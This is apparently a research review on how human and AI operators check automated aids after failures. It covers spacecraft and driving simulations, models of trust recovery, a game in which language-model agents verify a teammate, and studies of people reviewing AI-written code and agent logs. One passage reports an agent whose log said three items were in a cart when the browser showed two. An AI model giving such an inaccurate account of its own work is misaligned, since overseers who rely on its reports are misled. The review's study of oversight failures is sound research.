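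This combination explains fairly well why both groups checked so much, why the early-failure group checked slightly more, and why neither group's checking changed noticeably as trust rose. Twenty diagnoses may be too few to form a habit in the strict sense, but people can follow a deliberate rule from the first day.

It also leads to testable predictions. Students who had never received the instruction should check less from the start and reduce their checking more as their trust grows. If the researchers withdrew the instruction halfway through a session, students who had been checking only because they were told to should stop, while those who had learned to expect a certain mistake should continue. A first failure after a hundred correct diagnoses would have to change an established routine, so it might affect checking less than an early failure, which would help form the routine.

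### Cheap checks and a score near its maximum

The way the Berlin group measured trust and checking may explain part of the difference between them. One click opened a reading, so even a slight doubt was enough to make a check worthwhile. Trust could recover a long way before the remaining doubt became too small to justify a click. The checking score was also close to its maximum. If these features explain the result, checking should fall as trust returns when checks take more time or effort, or when the score starts further from its maximum.

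Evidence from AI systems suggests that people check much more when checking is convenient. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened in the same window as the verdict. About two-thirds of participants opened all of them, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, people had to follow links to outside websites, and only 10% to 28% did so.

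These studies differed in more than convenience. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have considered fact-checking more serious than answering ordinary questions, and that the explanations may have pointed them to the documents. The participants also had to decide whether to use the system's prediction or do more research, which encouraged them to examine the prediction. To isolate the effect of convenience, researchers would have to give the same claims to two randomly chosen groups and make the documents slower to open for one of them.

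The first Berlin experiment also suggests that effort matters, because students skipped the laborious control actions more often than the quick readings. But every student in the early-failure experiment had the same buttons to click, so the ease of checking alone cannot explain why those who had seen a failure checked more. The limited range of the score does not explain this either, since if anything it would have made the groups look more alike than they were.

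Quick checks and a limited score could, however, explain why the researchers saw no decline in checking as trust returned. Suppose opening a reading had taken 30 seconds instead of a moment, and the early-failure group had opened 90% of the readings at first and 70% by the end. We would then conclude that checking declined as trust returned, though perhaps more slowly than trust recovered. The published experiment cannot rule out that its students would have behaved this way if checking had taken longer.

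### How checking helps trust recover

Continued checking can itself help trust recover, because each check of a correct answer gives the operator fresh evidence that the aid works. An operator who opens every reading after a failure and finds the diagnosis right each time has good reason to trust the aid more.

People seem to need some outside evidence to tell good advice from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser that had been either right in every earlier conversation or wrong in every one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good advisers 67% of the time and the bad ones 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, they followed the good advisers 38% of the time and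 the bad ones 48%.

The researchers gave participants the correct answers, whereas an operator has to check the aid to get similar information. The experiments also suggest that failures affect reliance more than successes do. Participants tended to rely heavily on the AI advisers from the start, and they relied on them less after seeing mistakes but not more after getting good advice. Evidence of correct output might therefore restore trust after a failure without raising it much above its starting level. It does not always restore trust, however. In the Dalhousie experiment with feedback, trust stayed flat even as the aid improved.

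In the spacecraft simulation, the alarm showed students whether a repair had worked, so they could learn whether a diagnosis was right without checking it. Checking may have made a correct diagnosis more convincing, but trust could have recovered without it. With many other aids, users get no such signal. A lawyer who looks up every reference in an AI-written brief finds out how many are genuine. A colleague who files a similar brief unread may hear nothing until a judge complains, and may take the silence as a sign that all the references were genuine.

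Checking may also make it easier to rate an aid highly, because someone who tests every diagnosis before acting on it is not very vulnerable to a wrong one. A student in the early-failure group who planned to keep opening the readings could have called AFIRA trustworthy at the end of the third block without taking any risk. That rating might mean that the student would now accept a diagnosis unchecked, or only that the aid had worked well while the student was checking it. Researchers could distinguish the two by also asking how willing the student would be to confirm the next diagnosis without opening any readings.

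## Studies in which checking or use took a different course

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports that people in a driving simulator soon went back to watching videos after seeing the automation fail, although their trust in it was still recovering. This is almost the reverse of the Berlin result.

### Drivers who relaxed before their trust recovered

The 40 drivers had little or no experience with automated cars. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes each on the same simulated motorway, in a car that kept its lane and speed by itself. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. The researchers asked them over an intercom eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how long the drivers looked at the video and how long they watched the driving.

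On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. For half the drivers, the swerves came roughly 2 and 4 minutes into the drive if they drove at the speed limit, and for the others, 10 and 12 minutes. Ebinger and colleagues analysed recovery only in the early group, which had more than ten minutes of faultless driving after the swerves.

Trust in this group fell significantly after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second one ended, trust was already rising significantly, and it continued to rise over the next two ratings. The researchers describe it as fully recovered. Monitoring rose when the failure began and fell again as soon as it was over. By the end of the drive it did not differ significantly from its level at the start. The researchers had expected monitoring to decline slowly, in step with trust. (Their closing paragraph mistakenly has monitoring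 decrease after a failure, but in their results the drivers watched the road more.)

The order of recovery is uncertain. Ebinger and colleagues compared each minute of monitoring with the next and stopped at the first change that was not significant. They could therefore have missed a slow decline made up of small steps, especially with usable gaze data from only 19 drivers. Average attention to the video apparently kept rising after the first quick return. The researchers write that they cannot tell from their data whether trust and monitoring really recover differently.

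The experiment also lacked a group whose third drive was free of failures. In Berlin there was such a group, but no record of how thoroughly people had checked before the failure. The driving experiment shows that monitoring returned to its earlier level, but not whether it would have fallen below that level if the car had never swerved. If drivers normally watch the road less as they get used to a car, the early swerves could have left them more watchful than they would otherwise have been. There may therefore still have been a lasting effect like the one in Berlin, relative to people who had seen no failure.

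Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference well within chance (p = .63). This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that trust is more fragile at the start of a run, because the published figures are consistent with a late failure reducing trust by between 12 percentage points less and 19 points more than an early one. All the drivers had spent half an hour in the simulator before the third drive, so they were not complete beginners even when the failure came early. The researchers had tried to make the drives feel separate by telling drivers that each used a different version of the system.

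### Watching a road and testing a diagnosis

The tasks differ in several ways that could explain why the drivers relaxed and the Berlin students did not.

| | Spacecraft simulation in Berlin | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|
| How people could notice a failure | By opening readings beforehand, or from an alarm that stayed red after the wrong repair | By seeing the car leave its lane |
| What checking involved | Opening a few readings at each alarm | Watching the road continuously |
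| What competed with checking | Two short side tasks | A video |
| What the researchers told people | Always cross-check a diagnosis | Videos are allowed, but you are responsible for safety |
| Room for the measure to change | Almost none above 97% | Plenty in both directions |

Under the cost-and-loss rule, checking in advance is worth less when people can catch a failure in time without it. A driver can do this by looking up when the car starts to swerve, but a spacecraft operator who waits for signs of trouble will already have confirmed the wrong repair. The drivers may have learned from the two swerves that they would notice the next one too.

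A check also provides different information in the two tasks. A student who opens the right readings can tell for certain whether the current diagnosis is correct. A driver who glances at the road sees that the car is in its lane now, but learns little about where it will be in a minute. The driver would have to stop watching the video altogether to get the protection that a student got from three clicks.

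Some of the extra monitoring in the driving experiment was probably an immediate reaction to the failure rather than checking. A car drifting into the next lane attracts attention whether or not the driver trusts it, and the driver may have to steer it back. Such reactions may make up most of the sharp rise and fall in monitoring. The Berlin scores left them out because they covered only alarms that the aid diagnosed correctly.

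If visibility is the main reason, monitoring should stay high for longer after a failure that drivers can easily miss. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) studied such a failure in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*. In their simulator, an automated car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. On half of the drives a message told the driver to brake, and on the other half there was no warning. The 50 drivers included in the analysis rated the system 4.7 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.9 after drives without one.

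That rating averaged answers about whether people understood the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy, so a missing warning may have lowered the rating partly by making the system harder to understand. The researchers report no gaze data, and every drive included a failure, so the experiment doesn't show how monitoring changes once a silent fault is over. Repeating Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, but with silent faults, would test the explanation directly.

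### Taking back control

A driver who no longer trusts the automation can watch it more closely or switch it off. These responses look similar in the gaze data, because a driver steering by hand also has to watch the road, but only the driver who leaves it on is checking the automation.

Ebinger and colleagues counted how often people took over on their first two drives. The first was sunny and uneventful. The second combined heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and the researchers told the drivers that half of their pay depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount. Average trust fell from 5.7 on the first drive to 3.8 on the second. The average number of takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

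Trust, use and monitoring therefore all changed as expected, though rain gives a driver reason to watch the road in any car. Everyone also did the easy drive first, but the researchers argue that familiarity should have raised trust on the second drive, so the order would have hidden the effect of risk rather than created it. They do not report how often people took over in the minutes after the strong swerves, so we don't know whether use recovered when monitoring did, when trust did, or later than both.

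The classic work on this question again used the simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments there, and Lee and Moray published an article with the same title in 1994. The main finding is that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Someone who rates their trust at 6 out of 10 may use the automation if their self-confidence is 4 and switch it off if their self-confidence is 8.

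Trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias towards automatic or manual control together accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. In Patton's review, trust alone explained an average of 2%, but the two figures measure different things because Lee followed the same people from trial to trial, whereas the review compared different people. According to Gao and Lee, the 1994 model also used each person's previous use of the automation to predict their next use. Some of its success may therefore come from people's tendency to carry on as before.

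Lee and Moray found that both trust and use are slow to change, a tendency they call inertia. Use takes time to respond after trust changes, so an operator may continue to control a pump by hand after beginning to trust the automation again.

Practice at manual control can further delay the return to automation. Gao and Lee analysed a later experiment at a similar plant, in which self-confidence rose considerably when people took over from faulty automation. If an operator's trust falls from 8 to 4 and climbs back to 8, but self-confidence has meanwhile risen from 6 to 8, the operator no longer has a clear reason to switch the automation back on, so use may not recover even though trust has.

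In Lee's last experiment, people looked more often at automation they did not trust. We would expect this if people checked automation simply because they distrusted it. An operator who loses trust may therefore both watch the automation more and use it less, and one response may last longer than the other.

### Why use can return late

Gao and Lee's model shows how a delay arises. Each trial, the operator's trust moves part of the way towards the automation's perceived performance:

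T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n)

T is trust, B is the operator's belief about how well the automation works, and s sets how fast trust changes. Self-confidence follows the same rule, with the operator's belief about manual control in place of B. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using the automation turns it off only when this preference drops below −θ, and one working by hand turns it back on only when the preference rises above +θ.

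The values Gao and Lee fitted to the later experiment give s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27. The following example uses those values and omits the model's random fluctuations. Trust runs from 0 to 1, self-confidence stays at 0.6, and the operator immediately sees how well the automation is working. The automation fails completely for two trials.

| Trial | Automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Operator's choice at the end of the trial |
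|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working | 1.00 | +0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | Faulty | 0.50 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 2 | Faulty | 0.25 | −0.35 | Manual |
| 3 | Working | 0.63 | +0.03 | Manual |
| 4 | Working | 0.81 | +0.21 | Manual |
| 5 | Working | 0.91 | +0.31 | Automatic |

After trial 4, trust has regained three-quarters of what it lost and is well above self-confidence, but the operator is still working by hand. A person would need more trust to turn the automation back on than to leave it on. Similarly, someone who has started to open every reading might need more trust to stop than they would have needed to avoid starting, which would help produce the Berlin pattern.

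The example assumes that the operator can see how well the automation works even while controlling the plant by hand. Some aids, such as a photocopier's automatic sorting, can be judged only by using them. For these, the operator's belief in the model drifts slowly back towards what it was before using the aid. With the best-fitting drift rate, the operator in the example would take about 100 trials, instead of three, to return to automatic control.

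Even then, the operator would return to the automation only because the bad impression had faded. Nothing in those 100 trials would have shown that the fault was gone, and the operator would have returned just as soon if it were still there. In the model, an operator who expected little of the automation at first might never return.

Gao and Lee suggest that earlier studies disagreed because people can judge some aids without using them but not others. They describe trust in Lee and Moray's automatic pump as never recovering fully, while participants in two other studies started using automation again without delay once it had recovered. The explanation is plausible, but its support comes from simulations, and none of the studies compared ran the same task with both kinds of aid.

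The model has firmer support in the experiment to which Gao and Lee fitted it. Twenty-four people ran the plant through a long series of four-minute trials and usually kept it under either automatic or manual control for a whole trial, as a model with two thresholds would predict. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in use, but Gao and Lee had chosen its parameter values to fit these same data, so a good fit was partly guaranteed.

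Some participants in that experiment heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. Those who heard the informative sound adjusted their trust and use sooner after faults. People may therefore return to an aid sooner if they can tell how well it is working without relying on it.

### The hot stove effect

People learn little about an aid they have stopped using, as Lee and See pointed out, so a bad opinion of it can last. Researchers who study learning call this the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

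Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this bias follows from repeating what worked and avoiding what did not, even without fear of risk or dislike of novelty. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of restaurants. A diner who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it stays away and so keeps underrating it.

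In a hypothetical group, 100 people start using an aid that is right 90% of the time. Anyone whose first output is wrong gives up, and everyone else keeps using the aid and checking it. About 10 people give up having seen only one failure. The other 90 gradually learn that the aid is right about nine times in ten. If they all judge the aid by what they have seen, the average estimate across the 100 will be 81%, although nobody has misread the evidence.

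This can happen even when people do not abandon an aid completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) considers a learner who tries an option twice. The option's results average zero in the long run, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times; if they average below zero, only once more. A learner who starts with an average of +1 will end up, on average, at +0.17, because ten new results dilute the lucky start, while one who starts at −1 will still be at −0.67. Across all learners, the final average is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59% finish with an estimate that is too low.

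Denrell also proves the opposite case, which matters more for checking. If learners gather more evidence after a bad start than after a good one, their final average will be too high. Reversing the numbers in the example gives an average of +0.14. This case applies to operators who check an aid more after it fails. A bad first impression should then fade quickly, while an operator whose first impression was good checks less and has fewer chances to notice that it was too good.

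Two people who lose the same amount of trust after a failure can therefore end up with very different opinions of the aid. If one keeps using it and checks every output, then after 20 correct outputs that person has seen it be right 20 times out of 21. The other, who switches it off after the failure, has still seen it be right 0 times out of 1, however much it has improved since. The Berlin students were in the same position as the first person.

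Denrell's result applies most directly when people learn only from the cases they choose to examine. The Berlin students also learned from the alarm, so checking less would have biased their opinions less than if they had learned only by checking.

Denrell and March point out that learning slowly, or remembering less reliably, weakens the hot stove effect. Gao and Lee's operator, for example, returns to the automation because the bad impression fades. But the same forgetfulness leads people to persist with options that really are bad. Checking an aid's answers without acting on them may be a better solution when possible, because it provides new evidence without exposing the user to the aid's mistakes.

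### Language models that pay to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how much language models working in a team choose to verify each other's work, using a game that penalizes every check. Four agents try to escape from a room by assembling a password from the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

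In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and each keeps its remaining coins. A wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random.

The same language model played three of the agents. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. The game never announced D's errors, so the other agents could only infer them when endorsements conflicted or a volunteer died.

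Models differ in how much they check a stranger, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but carried nothing over to the next. In the main condition, a running summary carried information from game to game. If a model with this summary checked less than its memoryless version, Chen counted the difference as trust.

Chen tested six models. In one condition D was always right, and in another it was wrong only in the first of 11 games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right.

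| Model | Without memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checking by 58% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checking somewhat, though Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

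Chen writes that after one early failure, checking settled well above the level for a reliable teammate. This is true of Opus, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the teammate, D, about as much as it would have checked a stranger, even though D was right in ten games out of 11. But Sonnet checked as little as it did when D had never been wrong, and Flash checked slightly less. The comparison is rough because each model had only ten runs with the early failure and five with a reliable D, and the runs with a reliable D were not all fixed at 11 games.

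The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% in the memoryless version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 28% and 3%. The two Claude models directed about a quarter of their checks at D in both conditions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently treated the failure as evidence about D, while Opus became warier of the whole team.

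Checking decreased over the later games as D kept giving correct answers, but for most models it did not fall within 11 games to the level for a teammate that had always been reliable. Chen therefore finds a partial recovery that is slower than the original growth of trust. As in the Berlin result, one early failure still affected checking many correct answers later, but the models' checking decreased over time, whereas the students' showed no detectable change.

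#### Failures close together and far apart

Chen also tested whether two failures have a greater effect when they are consecutive. Detailed figures are available for the two Claude models.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 12% | 2.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 25% | 2.2 | 25% |
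| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 53% | 2.1 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 27% | 2.9 | 39% |

When D failed in the first two games, both models directed more than half of their checks at it. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5 instead, the share was much lower, and for Sonnet it was no higher than after a single failure. Chen suggests that the models carry their experience forward as a short story about the teammate. In this account, two failures in a row make D seem unreliable, while separate failures look more like accidents.

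Chen concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion for longer, which would not happen if a model only counted failures. This conclusion holds for the target of the checks but not for their number. Opus and Sonnet made almost the same number of checks per game whether the failures came in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. If trust means less checking overall, the timing of these failures hardly affected it.

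When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D than when the failures were far apart. That average understates the reaction because it includes the three games before the first failure. But even in the last three games, Opus aimed only 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the failures had come in games 1 and 2. The three good games at the start seem to have made Opus judge D less harshly. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, targeted D more at the end if it had failed after a good start.

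#### Why the game cannot separate trust from checking

Chen defines trust so that a model that keeps checking D does not yet trust it again. The experiment can therefore show that the effect of a failure persists, but it cannot show trust recovering while checking stays high. The Berlin students who rated the aid as highly as before but still opened every reading would not have recovered their trust by this measure.

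The definition suits Chen's purpose of finding out how a model will behave before someone puts it into a team. Excessive checking is harmful in that setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most checks, but its agents survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths.

To look for a split between trust and checking, Chen would need a second measure, such as asking each agent before its move how likely D's answer is to be right. After several reliable games, some agents cited D's record in their written reasoning as their reason not to check, which hints at what this measure might show. A model that put D's reliability at 95% after ten good games but still paid to check it would be behaving much more like the students.

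## Whether continued checking catches the next error

Checking protects an operator only if it leads them to reject a wrong answer, and that takes more than opening the right reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, describes monitoring as a search for cues that a person has to attend to, detect and interpret. An operator with an AVIS score of 100% can still open a flow meter without taking in the number, take it in without realising that it contradicts the diagnosis, or see the contradiction and confirm the diagnosis anyway.

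### Who followed the final wrong diagnosis

Of the 88 students in the Berlin experiment, 11 made a commission error by confirming the final wrong diagnosis.

| Early failure | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues compared the totals and found that students who had seen an early failure made significantly fewer errors (χ²(1) = 5.10, p < .03). With so few errors, Fisher's exact test is safer because it doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. For the same totals, it gives p ≈ .049, just below the usual threshold of .05.

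Almost all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 5 correct diagnoses, six students without an early failure followed the wrong advice, while no student with an early failure did (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .02). After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student. The 95% interval for that comparison runs from an error rate about 25 percentage points lower after an early failure to one about 16 points higher.

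Reichenbach and colleagues write that the students' continued checking "reduced the probability of a commission error". But their evidence on trust and checking comes from the long sessions, while most of their evidence on errors comes from other participants in the short sessions. The experiment therefore does not establish that an early failure still protected the students whose trust had time to recover from making errors.

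It doesn't show that the protection wore off either. The gap between the groups narrowed partly because students without an early failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, whereas growing complacency should have led to more. Chance could easily explain both that drop and the rise from 0 to 2 errors among students who had seen an early failure. Researchers would need about 65 people in each group, instead of 22, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the totals.

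The checking scores suggest that the benefit in the long sessions should have been small anyway. Students in those sessions skipped 8.0% of the necessary items without an early failure and 2.6% with one. If one reading exposed the wrong diagnosis and students skipped it as often as any other, about two of the 22 students without an early failure would have missed the error, compared with about one of the 22 with an early failure. The extra checking would have prevented roughly one error, which is the difference the researchers observed.

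By the same reasoning, a few extra clicks could hardly explain the six-error difference in the short sessions. The papers give no checking scores for these sessions, so the groups may have differed more in how much they checked. But the early failure may also have made students read more attentively, or made them more willing to believe a reading that contradicted the aid.

### Opening a reading without taking it in

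After a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers asked the student which diagnosis AFIRA had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. They compared the answers with the record of clicks.

Of the 11 students who made the error, five had opened everything they needed. Only one of these five could report the contradiction, and he gave no clear reason for confirming the diagnosis anyway. Three others said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low, and the fifth could not recall how two of the readings he had opened were related. All but four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall all the readings they had checked.

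Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers did not notice a gun on the dashboard.

The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow remembered what the aid's diagnosis implied. They may have misread the number because they expected it to be normal, or they may never have registered it and later reconstructed it from the diagnosis they had just confirmed. The recall test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

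The test is good evidence that four students had not registered the contradiction, but comparing them with the 77 successful students doesn't show that the four were usually less attentive. A reading that contradicts the diagnosis is surprising, so anyone who notices it will probably remember it. Students might recall routine readings poorly after a correct diagnosis too.

People may also perceive more than they report. In the first experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line appeared unexpectedly to one side. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but when these people were asked to choose which side the line had been on, 64% chose correctly, against 50% expected from guessing. Later experiments suggested that people are cautious about claiming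 to have noticed something. This caution is less of a problem in the Berlin test, which asked about specific readings. Its students may still have processed more than they could report, but not enough to stop them from confirming the diagnosis.

### Time spent on each reading

The researchers designed the recall test because of the first experiment in the 2012 article. In that experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the final wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after a complete check. Across both experiments, 16 of 29 commission errors came after the student had opened everything needed to check the diagnosis.

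The fault was not too difficult, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid identified it correctly. The students with an aid had not lost their diagnostic skill either. When they returned to manual work in the next block, the percentage of faults they diagnosed correctly did not differ significantly from before they used the aid.

The wrong diagnosis apparently misled people who could have found the answer themselves. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) found similar evidence in another process-control simulation. After several trials with a perfect aid, some participants received a wrong diagnosis and others none. Accuracy fell much more with the wrong diagnosis than with none.

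In the Berlin experiment, students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent significantly less time on each reading than those who caught the error (F(1,35) = 12.13, p < .01). The two groups had not differed in this way while the aid was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, and the others continued at their usual pace.

So people probably slowed down because they noticed the contradiction, since people who see an unexpected number stop to think about it. Time per reading can show that someone has noticed a problem, but in this experiment people's earlier pace did not predict who would miss one. Doctors in intensive care may respond similarly. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, they fixated on the AI system's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, 962 times on average compared with 704. The number of fixations alone doesn't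 show what the doctors concluded.

We can also calculate a minimum failure rate for complete checks. In the first experiment, 24 students with an aid rejected the wrong diagnosis. If all of them checked completely, 11 of 35 complete checks failed, or 31%. If some checked less, the failure rate was higher. The same calculation for the experiment with the early failure gives at least 5 of 82, or 6%. Complete checks can evidently fail often, but the rate varied considerably between two experiments with the same simulation.

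### The same search with fewer defects found

Later work from the same university suggests that people can search as thoroughly as before but find less. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students looked for defects in 320 blurred pictures of circuit boards. Moving the mouse brought a small square into focus, so the software could record how much of each board a student had examined. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were always right in the first three blocks, but in the fourth it missed five defects.

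Over the first three blocks, the groups did not differ significantly in how much of each board they uncovered or how long they searched. Yet students working with the robot found, on average, 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups said they had searched with a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept up the physical routine but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

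The result is tentative. The analysis covered 42 people, and the reported p of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give about .06. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, so a one-sided test is defensible. But they did not compare the groups' searching in the fourth block, so students with the robot may also have searched a little less thoroughly in that block.

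Drivers can likewise look at a danger and fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object.

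Some of these drivers may have seen the object but expected the car to avoid it. If so, they misinterpreted what they saw, whereas the three Berlin students who reported a normal nitrogen flow seem to have missed the evidence itself. A record of where people looked cannot distinguish between these two errors. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a follow-up with 54 of the drivers, instead tried to predict the crashes from behaviour during the whole drive.

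### People who review the work of AI systems

The Berlin students had learned which readings tested each diagnosis. Someone who reviews an AI system's work often has to decide what to check, so they can also miss an error by checking the wrong thing.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

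The researchers recorded how far participants got in 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect.

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which left 43 unresolved. Most of the unsuccessful programmers had run the wrong checks, and in 34 of the 43 attempts they never produced the evidence they needed. In five they produced it but did not recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Failure to recognise an error after the right check therefore accounted for a much smaller share of the failures than in Berlin, where more than half of the errors followed a complete check.

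Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it, but the longer time includes repairing the defect. Fixation frequency was not consistently related to success. Across all participants, fixations were less frequent on tasks where people resolved the defect, but among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, fixations were more frequent on the task where they resolved it.

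Checking also became more effective without becoming more common. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the next three, they resolved 18 of 35 hidden defects, compared with 10 of 36 in the first three. The share of attempts with extra checks stayed at about 91%, but participants recognised more of the defects. Learning about their failures may have taught them what to look for, but everyone completed the tasks in two rounds, so practice could also explain the improvement.

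People can also check an AI system's work by reading its own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person whose agent was ordering food online. The agent's log recorded that it had added three items to the cart, and the person read and believed it. The browser, an independent source, showed only two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. With so few participants, the test could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. But when people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than they were with the old display, which is a reason not to judge such displays by speed alone.

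Small errors are harder to catch than large ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

### Seeing the contradiction and following the aid anyway

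Wrong advice can strongly affect radiologists even though they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct classifications fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures don't show whether the radiologists overlooked something or saw it and doubted their own judgement.

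In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of tissue samples, medical experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, they then changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. Inattention to the sample cannot explain these errors, because the experts had evidently taken in enough of the evidence to judge it correctly. This 7% rate probably understates the risk when advice is wrong, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right.

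Following the advice also corrected 29 mistaken judgements. Deferring to an aid can be reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in medicine. It is much harder to justify in the spacecraft task, where the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. This may be why only one of the 11 Berlin students who made the error knew that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis.

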